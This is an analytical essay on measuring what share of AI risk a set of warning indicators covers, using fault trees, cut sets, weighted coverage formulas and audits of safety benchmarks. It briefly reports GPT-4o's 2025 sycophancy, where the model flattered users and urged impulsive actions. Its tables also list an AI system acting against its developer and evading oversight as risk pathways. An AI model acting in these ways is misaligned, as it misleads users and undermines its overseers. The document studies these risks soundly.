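# Measuring how much of the risk from AI a set of warning indicators covers

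## Harm pathways, capability indicators and risk

Warning indicators for AI are measurements that people repeat at intervals to try to foresee serious harms. Most of them track what AI systems can do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the capability thresholds in AI companies' published safety frameworks. A model that crosses one is supposed to trigger stronger security or a pause in deployment. The assessments that leading developers typically run concentrate on a few dangers, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and sudden loss of control over an AI system. How much warning these measurements can give depends on how harm reaches people, which does not always involve a measured capability.

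In early 2024 fraudsters used a digital clone of a senior manager to deceive an employee of Arup, an engineering firm, into transferring $25 million, according to the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud* (2025). Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, told the Forum that the thieves had compromised none of the firm's systems and called the theft "technology-enhanced social engineering".

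Suppose a security team had spent that winter testing whether AI models could write exploits, the small programs that turn a flaw in software into a way in, and the scores had stayed low throughout. The team would have been right about exploits, but Arup would still have lost the money, because the thieves did not need an exploit to take it. Arup does not appear to be an isolated case. *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an indictment that US prosecutors announced on November 5, 2026. They allege that a scheme targeted thousands of companies and took about $129 million, using AI imitations of chief executives among its tools.

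A *harm pathway* is a sequence of events that leads from a source, such as an AI capability, to a concrete harm. An *indicator* is something people measure regularly to get warning of a harm, such as a count of incidents or a benchmark score (a model's mark on a fixed set of test tasks). A *monitored capability* is an AI capability that at least one indicator in the set measures. A *bypass route* is a pathway to the same kind of harm that needs no monitored capability. For the imaginary team, the harm is the theft of a company's money, the monitored capability is exploit writing, and the cloned-manager fraud is a bypass route. Whether a pathway is a bypass route depends on the set of indicators. If the team starts testing how well AI imitates voices and faces, the cloned-manager fraud stops being a bypass route, even though the fraud itself has not changed.

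OpenAI's review process had a related gap in late April 2025, when the company behind ChatGPT released an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's reviews at the time included checks on whether potentially frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. The evaluations OpenAI did run generally looked good, as did a small trial with users, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update and began a full rollback within days.

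Sycophancy led to a different kind of harm from a cyberattack or a weapon, so strictly it was not a bypass route to either. It also involved no dangerous skill. Chin distinguishes hazards that arise when a model succeeds at something people do not want from those that arise when it fails at something they do want. Sycophancy is the second kind, and even an excellent test of dangerous skills would not detect it.

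### Capabilities and risks

A dangerous capability is different from a risk, though people often call it one, and the difference affects what an indicator can establish. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrate it with an ocean in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of modern risk analysis. The ocean is a hazard, which means a source of danger. The same ocean poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat and a small risk to someone crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

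Jackson and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI when they call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Whether a capability leads to harm depends on who wants to use it, how well the targets are defended, and many other circumstances. Chin likewise classifies capabilities as hazards because they have good and bad uses. For example, a model that knows a lot of biology can assist medical research or help someone make a weapon. A higher benchmark score is therefore evidence of a greater hazard, but it doesn't measure who is exposed to that hazard or how vulnerable they are.

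Risk itself, for Kaplan and Garrick, is the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, how bad are the consequences? Each scenario *s* gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan and Garrick formally define a hazard as a list of scenarios and the damage from each, without their probabilities. They add that the scenarios should not overlap, a condition that is easy to neglect. An analyst who lists "fraud by cloned voice" and "fraud against banks" as separate scenarios will double-count thefts that use a cloned voice to defraud a bank. Kaplan and Garrick also add a category for everything the list leaves out.

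*Expected harm* boils the set down to one number. Multiply each scenario's probability by its severity, then add up the products:

expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_Nx_N

Kaplan and Garrick thought the slogan "risk is probability times consequence" misleading, because it equates a likely small loss with an unlikely enormous one. A one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion both have an expected harm of $1 million, but few people would consider them equivalent. They preferred to keep a whole curve, which gives the probability of damage at or above each level. Damage can also come in several kinds, such as deaths and lost property, and combining them into a single total requires deciding how much weight to give each kind.

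The objection is good, and it has no complete answer. But measuring the share of the risk that a set of indicators covers requires a total, and expected harm provides one. The drawback is that two sets of indicators can leave the same expected harm uncovered when one misses regular frauds and the other misses a small chance of catastrophe.

### Event trees, fault trees and cut sets

Engineers have two standard ways to set out how a harm comes about. An *event tree* works forwards from an initiating event and splits at each point where things can go well or badly, with a probability on every branch.

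In an example with invented figures, fraudsters make 100 attempts in a year to steal from a company with a cloned voice. In 90 of them the employee is suspicious, which ends the attempt. In the other 10 the employee believes the voice and places the payment order. In half of those 10, a second person has to approve the order and stops it. Of the 5 payments that go out, the bank freezes 1 in time and 4 are lost. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities at each step, 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. If the average theft is $5 million, the expected harm is $20 million a year.

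The tree makes it easier to see that harm depends on more than capability. Suppose voice cloning improves until 20 employees in 100 believe it. Thefts double to 8. They also double if the cloning stays the same but the fraudsters make 200 attempts, which AI may allow by making each attempt cheaper. Jackson and colleagues report both effects from modelling of AI-enabled cyberattacks, with better odds at individual steps and more attacks in the same time. They also report lower barriers for novices and easier coordination between the stages of an attack. A test of voice quality would detect only the improvement in cloning. If the company makes a second approval compulsory and enforces it, thefts along this branch fall to almost nothing, however good the cloning is.

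To build a *fault tree*, an analyst starts from the harm, called the top event, and works backwards to the conditions that would have to be true for it to occur. The *Fault Tree Handbook*, a 1981 manual from the US nuclear regulator, describes the method. Conditions are joined by an OR gate if any one of them is enough to produce the event above, and by an AND gate if all of them have to hold.

Let the top event T be that a large sum leaves the company for a thief's account. Two conditions have to hold together: a false payment order gets into the system, and no second person checks it. Call the missing check N. The false order can get in if an attacker breaks into the payment software with an AI-written exploit (X), or if an AI imitation of a manager persuades an employee to place it (M). So N sits under an AND gate, alongside an OR gate that joins X and M. With "+" for *or* and "·" for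 *and*, the tree becomes

T = (X + M) · N

and it multiplies out much as in school algebra:

T = X · N + M · N

Each term on the right is a *cut set*, a combination of conditions that is enough to produce the harm but would not be if any one of them were removed. X, M and N together would also produce the theft, but they are not a cut set, because M and N are enough without X. Cut sets can differ in size. In the handbook's example, two pumps push water through a single valve to a reactor. The water stops if the valve fails closed, which is a cut set of one condition, or if both pumps fail, which is a cut set of two.

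The imaginary security team was measuring X. The second cut set, M · N, does not contain X, so it would be unchanged even if AI had no skill at exploits. In a fault tree, a bypass route is a cut set like this one, with no monitored capability in it. N appears in both cut sets and is a fact about the company's payment rules, which no test of an AI model would reveal.

### Why coverage is hard to check for AI

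For ordinary computer break-ins, people can look up how attackers get in. Verizon, a telecommunications company, publishes a yearly report that pools cases from police forces, incident response firms and national emergency teams. *2026 Verizon DBIR* (Underhill, 2026) gives the latest figures, in which 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw and 13% with the abuse of login credentials. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this is the first time in the report's 19-year history that stolen credentials have not ranked first. Someone who tracks exploits therefore knows that the indicator concerns the first step in a bit under a third of recorded breaches, and that this share changes over time. The share doesn't directly measure damage, because a leaked mailing list counts as much as a breach that forces a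 hospital to close its wards.

Nobody can draw up that table for the worst harms from AI, because those harms have never happened. Jackson and colleagues compare this with floods, where an insurer can check a model against records of past floods. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for catastrophes to test the model would defeat its purpose, which is to help prevent them.

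People can still assign a probability to an event that has never occurred if "probability" means a degree of confidence. Kaplan and Garrick use the word this way and reserve "frequency" for the result of repeated trials. They calibrate confidence with a lottery, so a probability of 0.632 is the confidence that a blind draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 will give 632 or less. On this view, two rational people with identical evidence should arrive at the same probability. The definition is reasonable, but with so little evidence, a small change of assumption can move the number a long way, and there will be no later count of events to correct it against.

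A reactor has a parts list, and its engineers can broadly specify in advance how the parts fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not true of advanced AI, which has open-ended abilities and operates in open-ended settings. The range of misuse already on record supports this argument. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven harm areas, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. All of these operations used a single family of models, Anthropic's Claude, and each harm area presumably contains many pathways.

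Even when someone monitors a pathway, they can measure the wrong thing. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separated the high-risk actors from the low-risk ones, but "orchestration" did. Orchestration is roughly how well an actor coordinates the tools and steps of an attack. A benchmark of technical skill could therefore be relevant to the hacking pathway and still miss what makes an attacker dangerous.

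Reducing the risk on monitored pathways can also make a system seem safer than it is. The *Fault Tree Handbook* gives an example in which engineers consider only failures with a probability of about one in 1,000 or more. They duplicate the parts, so that a failure now requires two faults at once, and calculate a risk of one in a million. But they left out other failures with a probability of around one in 10,000, which now dominate and make the actual risk about a hundred times higher than they calculated. Something similar could easily happen with AI. If companies put their safeguards where their indicators are, the monitored pathways become safer and a growing share of the remaining risk comes from pathways that bypass the indicators.

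A set of indicators covers only the share of expected harm from AI that lies on pathways where the indicators measure something the harm depends on. A year of flat scores is good news if that share is nine-tenths, but leaves most of the danger unexamined if it is one-tenth.

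## What it means to cover a share of the pathways

Anyone calculating what share of the danger a set of indicators covers has to choose how to measure the total. Different choices give very different answers, even for a short list of pathways. In the invented example below, an analyst has listed five harm pathways that don't overlap and estimated the probability that each occurs in a given year and the damage it would cause in dollars, including a dollar value for deaths.

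| Pathway | Yearly probability | Damage | Expected harm a year | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI-aided attack on infrastructure | 2% | $50bn | $1.0bn | Yes |
| B: automated mass fraud | 20% | $3bn | $0.6bn | Yes |
| C: engineered pathogen released with a model's help | 0.1% | $2,000bn | $2.0bn | No |
| D: simultaneous failure of deployed AI agents | 1% | $40bn | $0.4bn | Yes |
| E: an AI system acting against its developer | 0.2% | $500bn | $1.0bn | No |
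| Total | | | $5.0bn | |

The figures are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. Getting real ones is hard and is a separate subject. The analyst has three indicators: a benchmark of exploit writing, which pathway A requires; a test of how well AI imitates people, which B requires; and a test of how well AI agents pass work to one another, which D requires.

A *covered pathway* is one that cannot be completed without at least one monitored capability. Pathways A, B and D meet that definition, and C and E do not. The share the analyst has covered ranges from 0% to 98.7%, depending on the measure.

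### One formula, several weights

Give each pathway a mark c, which is 1 if the pathway is covered and 0 if it is not, and a weight w for how much it matters. Then

coverage = Σ cᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Σ means "add up over every pathway on the list". Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, use this formula to report how much of a planned AI evaluation the testers have carried out. Their items are criteria that a system should meet. For instance, a chatbot giving advice in a measles outbreak should ask about vaccination before it answers. If every item has the same weight, the formula reduces to the plain count that software testers already use.

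The measures differ only in the weight they use, except that the last row has an extra factor. A pathway's yearly probability is p, its damage is x, and the chance that an indicator on it gives a warning in time is d.

| Measure | Weight | Result | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 3 / 5 = 60% | Which pathways to build an indicator for next |
| Summed probability | p | 23 / 23.3 = 98.7% | How to staff a team that responds to incidents |
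| Expected harm (*risk-weighted coverage*) | p × x | 2.0 / 5.0 = 40% | How to divide a budget for reducing total losses |
| Expected harm above $100bn | p × x if x is over $100bn, otherwise 0 | 0 / 3.0 = 0% | Whether to rely on the set for warning of a catastrophe |
| *Detection-weighted coverage* | p × x, with d as an extra factor on top | 1.54 / 5.0 = 31% | How far to rely on the alarms |

The count's one advantage is that it requires no estimates. Readers can see that two of the five pathways have no indicator without agreeing on the odds of a pandemic. But the count gives a $3 billion fraud the same weight as a $2 trillion pandemic.

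If each event can happen at most once a year, summed probability is the expected number of events a year. The total is 0.233, of which 0.23 is on covered pathways, so when a listed event does happen, it will nearly always be on a covered pathway. That is useful to an incident team, but the high share is due almost entirely to fraud. If the analyst lost the imitation test, and B with it, the covered share of summed probability would fall from 98.7% to 13%, while risk-weighted coverage would fall from 40% to 28%.

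Severity alone can't set the weights either. Hollek and colleagues have experts set each weight by the consequences of a bad answer, which seems reasonable for a chatbot that may get any of the questions on any day. If the analyst used the damage column as the weights, coverage would be $93 billion out of $2,593 billion, or under 4%. The pathogen dominates the total, although B is 200 times as likely.

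Risk-weighted coverage is the best default for a general question about risk, because it's the only simple measure here that accounts for both probability and damage for every pathway. But it shouldn't be the only measure used. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus among the experts at their workshop that different governance questions need different risk models, and that a model good enough for one purpose may be inadequate for another. The same is true of a coverage figure, because it depends on a risk model.

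### The same count with very different risk

Nuclear regulators encountered the difference between counts and shares of risk more than twenty years ago. In *Risk-Based Performance Indicators*, Hamzehee, Youngblood and colleagues (2002) developed indicators for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) meant to reveal a decline in a plant's safety before it became unacceptable. An appendix, the NRC's *Assessment of RBPI Coverage*, works out how much of the risk those indicators track.

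The harm here is damage to the reactor core. If every pathway leads to the same damage, x cancels out of the formula, and summed probability and expected harm give the same answer. The appendix treats core damage roughly this way, and reports what share of the expected frequency of core damage comes from each kind of initiating event (the mishap that starts an accident).

Every plant had the same three plant-specific indicators for initiating events, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam system. At each of two plants from the same manufacturer, CE Plant 4 and CE Plant 12, the model contained 13 important initiating events, so the indicators covered 3 out of 13, or 23%. But those three events accounted for 67% of the core damage frequency at Plant 4 and 1% at Plant 12.

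The regulator also tracked some events across the whole industry. Adding those brings both plants to 7 out of 13, and the shares to 93% and 68%. This narrows the gap, but industry-wide indicators are weaker, since an industry-wide trend can stay flat while one plant gets worse. The counts and the shares come from different models of the plants, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in models is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 67% and 1%.

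A set of indicators can be incomplete without being bad. The NRC (2020) describes its performance indicators as part of a broad sample, alongside inspections, and says they are not intended to cover every aspect of a plant. Covering 40% of the pathways for AI would be less worrying if somebody were inspecting the remaining 60% by other means.

### Coverage above a severity threshold

Someone whose job is to prevent catastrophes may not care about B at all. For that person, both sums should include only the pathways whose damage exceeds some limit L:

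coverage above L = Σ cᵢpᵢxᵢ / Σ pᵢxᵢ, over pathways with xᵢ > L

If L is $100 billion, only pathways C and E remain. The indicators cover neither, so the share covered is 0%. The analyst's 40% came entirely from pathways to smaller disasters.

Coverage depends heavily on the choice of L. At $1 billion, all five pathways qualify and coverage returns to 40%. At $10 billion, B drops out and coverage falls to 32%, and at $45 billion, D drops out too and it falls to 25%. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk by events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to Jackson and colleagues. The indicators look moderately useful at that $1 billion limit but useless at $100 billion. Anyone who publishes a coverage figure should include the limit used, and preferably the figures for several limits.

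Using a single damage figure for each pathway, such as $50 billion for an infrastructure attack, can also distort coverage, because the damage could vary widely. Suppose A's 2% chance consists of a 0.1% chance of a $500 billion attack and a 1.9% chance of one costing about $26 billion. Expected harm is still $1.0 billion, but half of it now comes from attacks above the $100 billion limit. Coverage above the limit rises from 0% to 14% ($0.5 billion out of $3.5 billion), even though the indicators are the same.

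Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) recognise a version of this problem in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which builds risk estimates from scenarios, benchmark scores and expert judgment. Their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes. They say this probably underestimates the total risk if a few rare losses are enormous, and recommend modelling such losses separately. Measuring coverage above a threshold requires that separate model.

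Real AI indicators may well perform worst on the most severe harms. The NRC's appendix has no indicator for medium and large leaks of reactor coolant because they happen too rarely for an indicator that counts events to be useful. Capability tests avoid this problem because people can run them before any harm occurs, but someone still has to know which capability the rare pathway depends on.

### Dividing the list differently

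Suppose the analyst decides that "automated mass fraud" is too vague and replaces B with four types of fraud, each with a 5% yearly probability and $3 billion in damage. All four need the monitored imitation skill. The list now has eight pathways, six of them covered, so coverage by count has risen from 60% to 75%, even though nobody has built an indicator or prevented a crime. If the analyst had instead split C into four kinds of pathogen, coverage would have fallen to 3 out of 8, or 38%.

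Risk-weighted coverage stays at 40% in both cases. The four frauds still add up to $0.6 billion of expected harm, and the four pathogens to $2.0 billion. Summed probability doesn't change either.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used list of the techniques that attackers use against computer systems. A July 2020 revision (MITRE, 2020) cut the list from 266 techniques to 156, with 272 sub-techniques underneath. "Brute force", which covers various ways of guessing passwords, became a heading with four sub-techniques. The percentage of the list that a security product covers could therefore have changed with the revision, even if the product's detection rules stayed exactly the same.

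Those percentages matter commercially. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), found at least 19 security vendors using ATT&CK in their advertising. They also cite a survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked. A company may find it cheaper to raise its percentage by choosing a favorable way of counting than by detecting more attacks.

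Analysts have even more freedom in how they divide up the pathways for AI. Murray and colleagues combined established lists of attackers, targets and methods for cyberattacks and got 560 possible scenarios. They then selected a small set based on past incidents, plausibility and how AI helps attackers. That set is about 1% of the scenarios by count, but this percentage doesn't measure how much of the risk the set accounts for.

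Dividing a pathway leaves the risk-weighted figure unchanged only if each part has the same mark as the whole. If one of the four frauds turns out to work without any imitation, it is a bypass route that the broad label was hiding. Its $0.15 billion then counts as uncovered, and coverage falls to 37%. The new figure is a correction, because the analyst has learned something about fraud and not just divided the pathway differently.

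That supports using finer lists, up to a point. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research centre, now divides ATT&CK techniques into "implementations", distinct ways of carrying out the same technique. A rule that detects one implementation may well miss another. But each further division of an AI pathway requires someone to estimate another probability, and many participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data could support much more detail. Dividing a category can also change how likely people judge it to be, which would change even the risk-weighted figure.

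### Accuracy, redundancy and completeness

A pathway gets c = 1 whether its indicator is excellent or terrible. Detection-weighted coverage corrects for this with the detection chance d:

detection-weighted coverage = Σ cᵢdᵢpᵢxᵢ / Σ pᵢxᵢ

In the example, the chances of a timely alarm are 0.8 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for D. The numerator is 0.80 + 0.54 + 0.20 = $1.54 billion, or 31% of the total, so more than two-thirds of the expected harm would arrive without a timely alarm. This is the most useful figure for someone who plans to wait for an alarm before acting.

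Hollek and colleagues would object to publishing that number alone. They insist on reporting coverage and performance side by side and never merging them, because a merged score can hide the fact that most of the planned tests were never run, even if the system passed every test it took. They are right, and the objection applies here too. The analyst's 31% comes from covering 40% of the risk with indicators that catch 77% of the harm on those pathways, so this set needs new indicators for the pathways it misses. A set that covered all of the risk but caught only 31% of the harm would give the same result, though it would need better indicators instead.

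The formula also ignores false alarms, and a detection chance means little without the false alarm rate. An alarm that is always on has d = 1, so the analyst could raise the figure from 31% to its ceiling of 40% by leaving all three alarms on permanently. Hamzehee and colleagues wanted their indicators to avoid both missing a real decline and mistaking normal variation for one.

Security products show how much this can matter. In the three commercial rule sets that Virkud and colleagues compared, the rules covered between 48% and 55% of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. Without the rules rated low or medium risk, whose alerts analysts are less likely to prioritise, coverage dropped to 25% or 26%. Among 37 specific threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two products had rules for, vendors sometimes labelled the same behaviour as different techniques. Two vendors can therefore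 both claim to cover a technique without detecting the same attacks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* similarly found, for 144 Windows detection rules, that matching rules to techniques did not show how deep or how good the coverage was.

Redundancy, meaning several indicators on one pathway, doesn't affect coverage. One of the products had 142 rules for a single technique, while about 10% to 13% of all ATT&CK techniques, depending on the product, had just one rule. Each of these techniques counts once. Extra indicators can still improve detection. If the analyst adds a second test for D that also has a 0.5 chance of sounding, and the two tests fail independently, the chance that at least one sounds is 0.75. Detection-weighted coverage then rises from 31% to 33%, while risk-weighted coverage stays at 40%. The second test adds nothing if both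 fail for the same reason.

Each of these percentages is a share of the risk on the list. The share of the true total risk that the list contains is a separate quantity, called completeness. If the analyst's five pathways held only half of the true risk and the indicators covered none of the rest, 40% coverage of the list would be 20% coverage of the true risk. A company that reports covering 80% of a short list may therefore be monitoring less of the true risk than one that reports covering 40% of a long list, so Hollek and colleagues allow a comparison between two coverage figures only when both refer to the same declared space.

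### Hard cases for the definition

The definition of a covered pathway depends on what the pathway cannot do without, and this is not always clear.

Suppose that in A, attackers can enter a power company's network either with an exploit or by tricking an employee with an AI imitation of a colleague. Neither skill is necessary, because each can replace the other. A is still covered, since attackers need at least one of the two and the analyst monitors both. Coverage therefore has to be worked out for the whole set of indicators together. If a budget cut ends the imitation test, B is no longer covered, as expected, but neither is A, because attackers can now get in using a skill that the analyst doesn't monitor. Only D is still covered, and risk-weighted coverage falls from 40% to 8%.

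A skill that helps with a pathway but isn't needed for it is harder to classify. For example, the analyst might add a test of how well models solve problems that come up in laboratory work. This skill would make C easier, but a capable group might manage with other kinds of help from the model. By the strict definition, C is still not covered, and the figure remains 40%.

*Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) compares a generated security model with a hidden list of threats and reports three scores, which differ in how they treat partial matches. Strict coverage counts only the threats that the security model covers fully, weighted coverage also counts each partial match as half, and relaxed coverage counts partial matches as full. With 5 full and 6 partial matches out of 11 threats, the scores are 45%, 73% and 100%. If the analyst treats C as a partial match, the corresponding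 risk-weighted figures are 40%, 60% and 80%.

Using three scores is more honest than using one, but scoring help at exactly half is arbitrary. It's better to split the pathway into the part that depends on the monitored skill and the part that doesn't. If C would have a yearly probability of 0.04% without the laboratory help and 0.1% with it, then 0.06 percentage points depend on the skill. That part accounts for $1.2 billion of expected harm and is covered. The remaining $0.8 billion comes from a bypass route, so coverage is $3.2 billion out of $5.0 billion, or 64%. The split requires an estimate of what would happen without the skill, which may be very uncertain but is at least an estimate of something real.

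To keep their detailed risk models manageable, Murray and colleagues leave out steps that a scenario doesn't need in order to succeed. A skill that helps but isn't required therefore has no step of its own, and an analyst who looks only at the steps could conclude that it is irrelevant. But the skill may still raise the number of people who try or the number of attempts they make.

Slow, cumulative harm fits worst. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method applies to diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. Such a harm may have no initiating event and no date on which it happens, in which case it can't be given a yearly probability.

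One way to include a slow harm in the table is to define an event, such as "youth employment falls by a tenth within five years", and estimate its probability. But the threshold is arbitrary, and a fall of 9% would count as no harm. Another way is to drop the probability and enter the expected loss for each year directly. If a slow harm costs $2 billion a year and no indicator covers it, the total expected loss rises to $7.0 billion and risk-weighted coverage falls from 40% to 29%. The second method seems better, provided that the analyst also looks beyond one year, because a yearly table gives little weight to a harm that costs little this year and a great deal in ten years.

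The test for coverage needs rewording as well, since a slow harm is never "completed". The analyst can ask instead how much of the loss would continue if the monitored capability didn't exist. Detection is harder to adapt. A warning of an attack is in time if it comes before the damage is done, but a slow harm does its damage gradually, so there is no such deadline. The useful measure is how much of the future loss people could still prevent when the indicator moves, which depends on how quickly they can respond.

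## What audits of AI benchmarks and company frameworks find covered

Risk-weighted coverage requires a probability and a damage figure for every pathway, and nobody has an agreed set of those for AI. Several research groups have therefore taken a simpler approach, recording which risks on a list each existing test or company policy addresses. A regulator can use such an audit to find risks that nobody is testing for. Its percentages are easy to misread, though, because they are usually shares of tests or questions, not of risk.

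### General benchmarks and the EU's list

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The team took 13 capabilities (such as offensive hacking) and 9 "propensities" (behavioral tendencies, such as discriminating against a group of people) from the Code.

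Researchers chose a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the questions, and it could put one question in several categories. To check its sorting, they labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model scored 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities, which is good for such a subjective task.

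On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the questions concern hallucination, where a model presents something false as fact, and 31.2% concern unreliable performance. Because some questions fall into more than one category, the shares for all the categories add up to about 136%. Only 31 questions concern offensive hacking, and 17 concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None concern evading human oversight, self-replication, autonomous AI development, or collusion or conflict between AI systems.

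Even the large counts come mostly from questions written to test something else. MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplies 88,648 of the questions on hallucination, because the classification counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Another 9,502 questions are classified as testing whether a model can handle images and sound, but most of them only describe a picture in words. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment, a conflict between a model's goals and what people intend, are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

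Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the Code's four main risks:

| Risk | Questions credited to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the central skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (persuading or deceiving) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (knowledge of such weapons) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive hacking) |
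| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading oversight) |

Prandi and colleagues call the third column "coverage", and take the 88.2% as a sign that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. That seems too generous, because nearly all the questions behind the figure are about hallucination and bias, and a model that never hallucinates could still be very good at manipulating people.

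The percentage of questions that deal with manipulation also doesn't measure how much of the manipulation risk they cover, because its denominator is the number of questions rather than the amount of risk. Suppose the three indicators in the invented example have 900 questions on exploits, 90 on imitation and 10 on passing work between agents. Pathway A would have 90% of the questions, although it accounts for 20% of the expected harm. Adding another 9,000 questions on exploits would raise A's share to 99% without covering any new pathway.

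Counting categories avoids this problem but requires deciding how many questions a category needs to count as covered. Of the 22 categories, 17 (77%) have at least one question. The share falls to 55% if a category needs 100 questions and to 27% if it needs 1,000.

The audit's biggest limitation is its choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks because they have little direct bearing on safety. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark, although they found in company documents that OpenAI and Anthropic both use it. The audit also omits the companies' own dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI, for example, tests whether its models can help at each of five stages of making a biological weapon, so 17 exam questions are a poor guide to what the company measures.

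Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests from outside specialists, but argue that the public can't use unpublished evidence to hold a company to account. That is a good argument about compliance, but it matters less for early warning, because a confidential test can still reveal a danger.

The hand-labelled sample also does little to confirm the smallest counts. It contains about one question in 330, so on average it would include only 0.1 questions from a category of 31. The counts of zero are still believable, because there is no reason for a general-knowledge exam to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

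The Code's four main risks remain current. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework uses the same four headings as the Code, which supports the headings in the table but doesn't confirm each of the 22 finer categories.

### Benchmarks designed for safety

General exams contain few questions about danger, as one would expect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks designed specifically for safety and sorted them by how well people understood the risk beforehand.

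They classed 170 of the 210, or 81%, as tests of "known knowns". These check for a familiar problem using prompts fixed in advance, such as a standard set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards). Another 33 test "known unknowns" by searching for new forms of a familiar problem, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one works. Only 5 test "unknown knowns", problems that specialists have documented but safety testers tend to neglect, such as a model performing worse on data unlike its training data. The last 2 look for "unknown unknowns", behaviour that nobody had predicted.

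Yu and colleagues caution that their counts show trends and are not precise. The counts also can't show how much of the risk falls in each of the four groups. It would be sensible for most benchmarks to test the familiar problems if those caused nearly all the harm, but 2 benchmarks would be alarmingly few if most of the harm came from behaviour that nobody had predicted.

The benchmarks also provide little of the information needed to weight the risks. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those have a principled basis for the levels they use. In 166, the main or only result is a pass or failure rate. An analyst who wanted a damage figure for each pathway would usually have to get it elsewhere.

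Yu and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to weight each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. They take the rates at which Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused harmful requests in a benchmark, and combine them with the frequency of such requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots:

expected failures = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

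| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The last two results differ from those that Yu and colleagues print, which are 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content. Their own inputs multiply to about 0.0015 and 0.0090. With the corrected figures, failures on sexual content are about six times as common as failures on violence, rather than about a tenth as common. The corrected figures support their argument better, because violence looks like the model's worst category going by refusal rates alone, and the weighting changes that.

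This weighting still leaves out severity. A failure on self-harm would have to be about 820 times as harmful as a failure on sexual content for the two to matter equally. Some people might think it is, and the table can't show whether they are right. Frequency is an especially poor guide to catastrophes. If one person in a hundred million asks for help with a pathogen, that request will hardly show up in a sample of ordinary conversations.

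In a second example, Yu and colleagues do include damage, estimating what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform in a year. They take GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on a benchmark (0.6%) and multiply it by the share of queries that try to trick the model into such a failure (about 1%), the chance that a failure leads to legal action (0.2%), the number of queries (3.6 million) and average damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000. With the same benchmark score but damages of $2.9 million per case, a high but possible figure, it would be about $1.3 million.

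Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios where a suicide attempt leads to injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. But far more teenagers use ChatGPT, so they estimated the potential harm from OpenAI's model at about 14 times that from Anthropic's. They present this estimate as an illustration, not a count of people harmed.

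### Tests of AI agents

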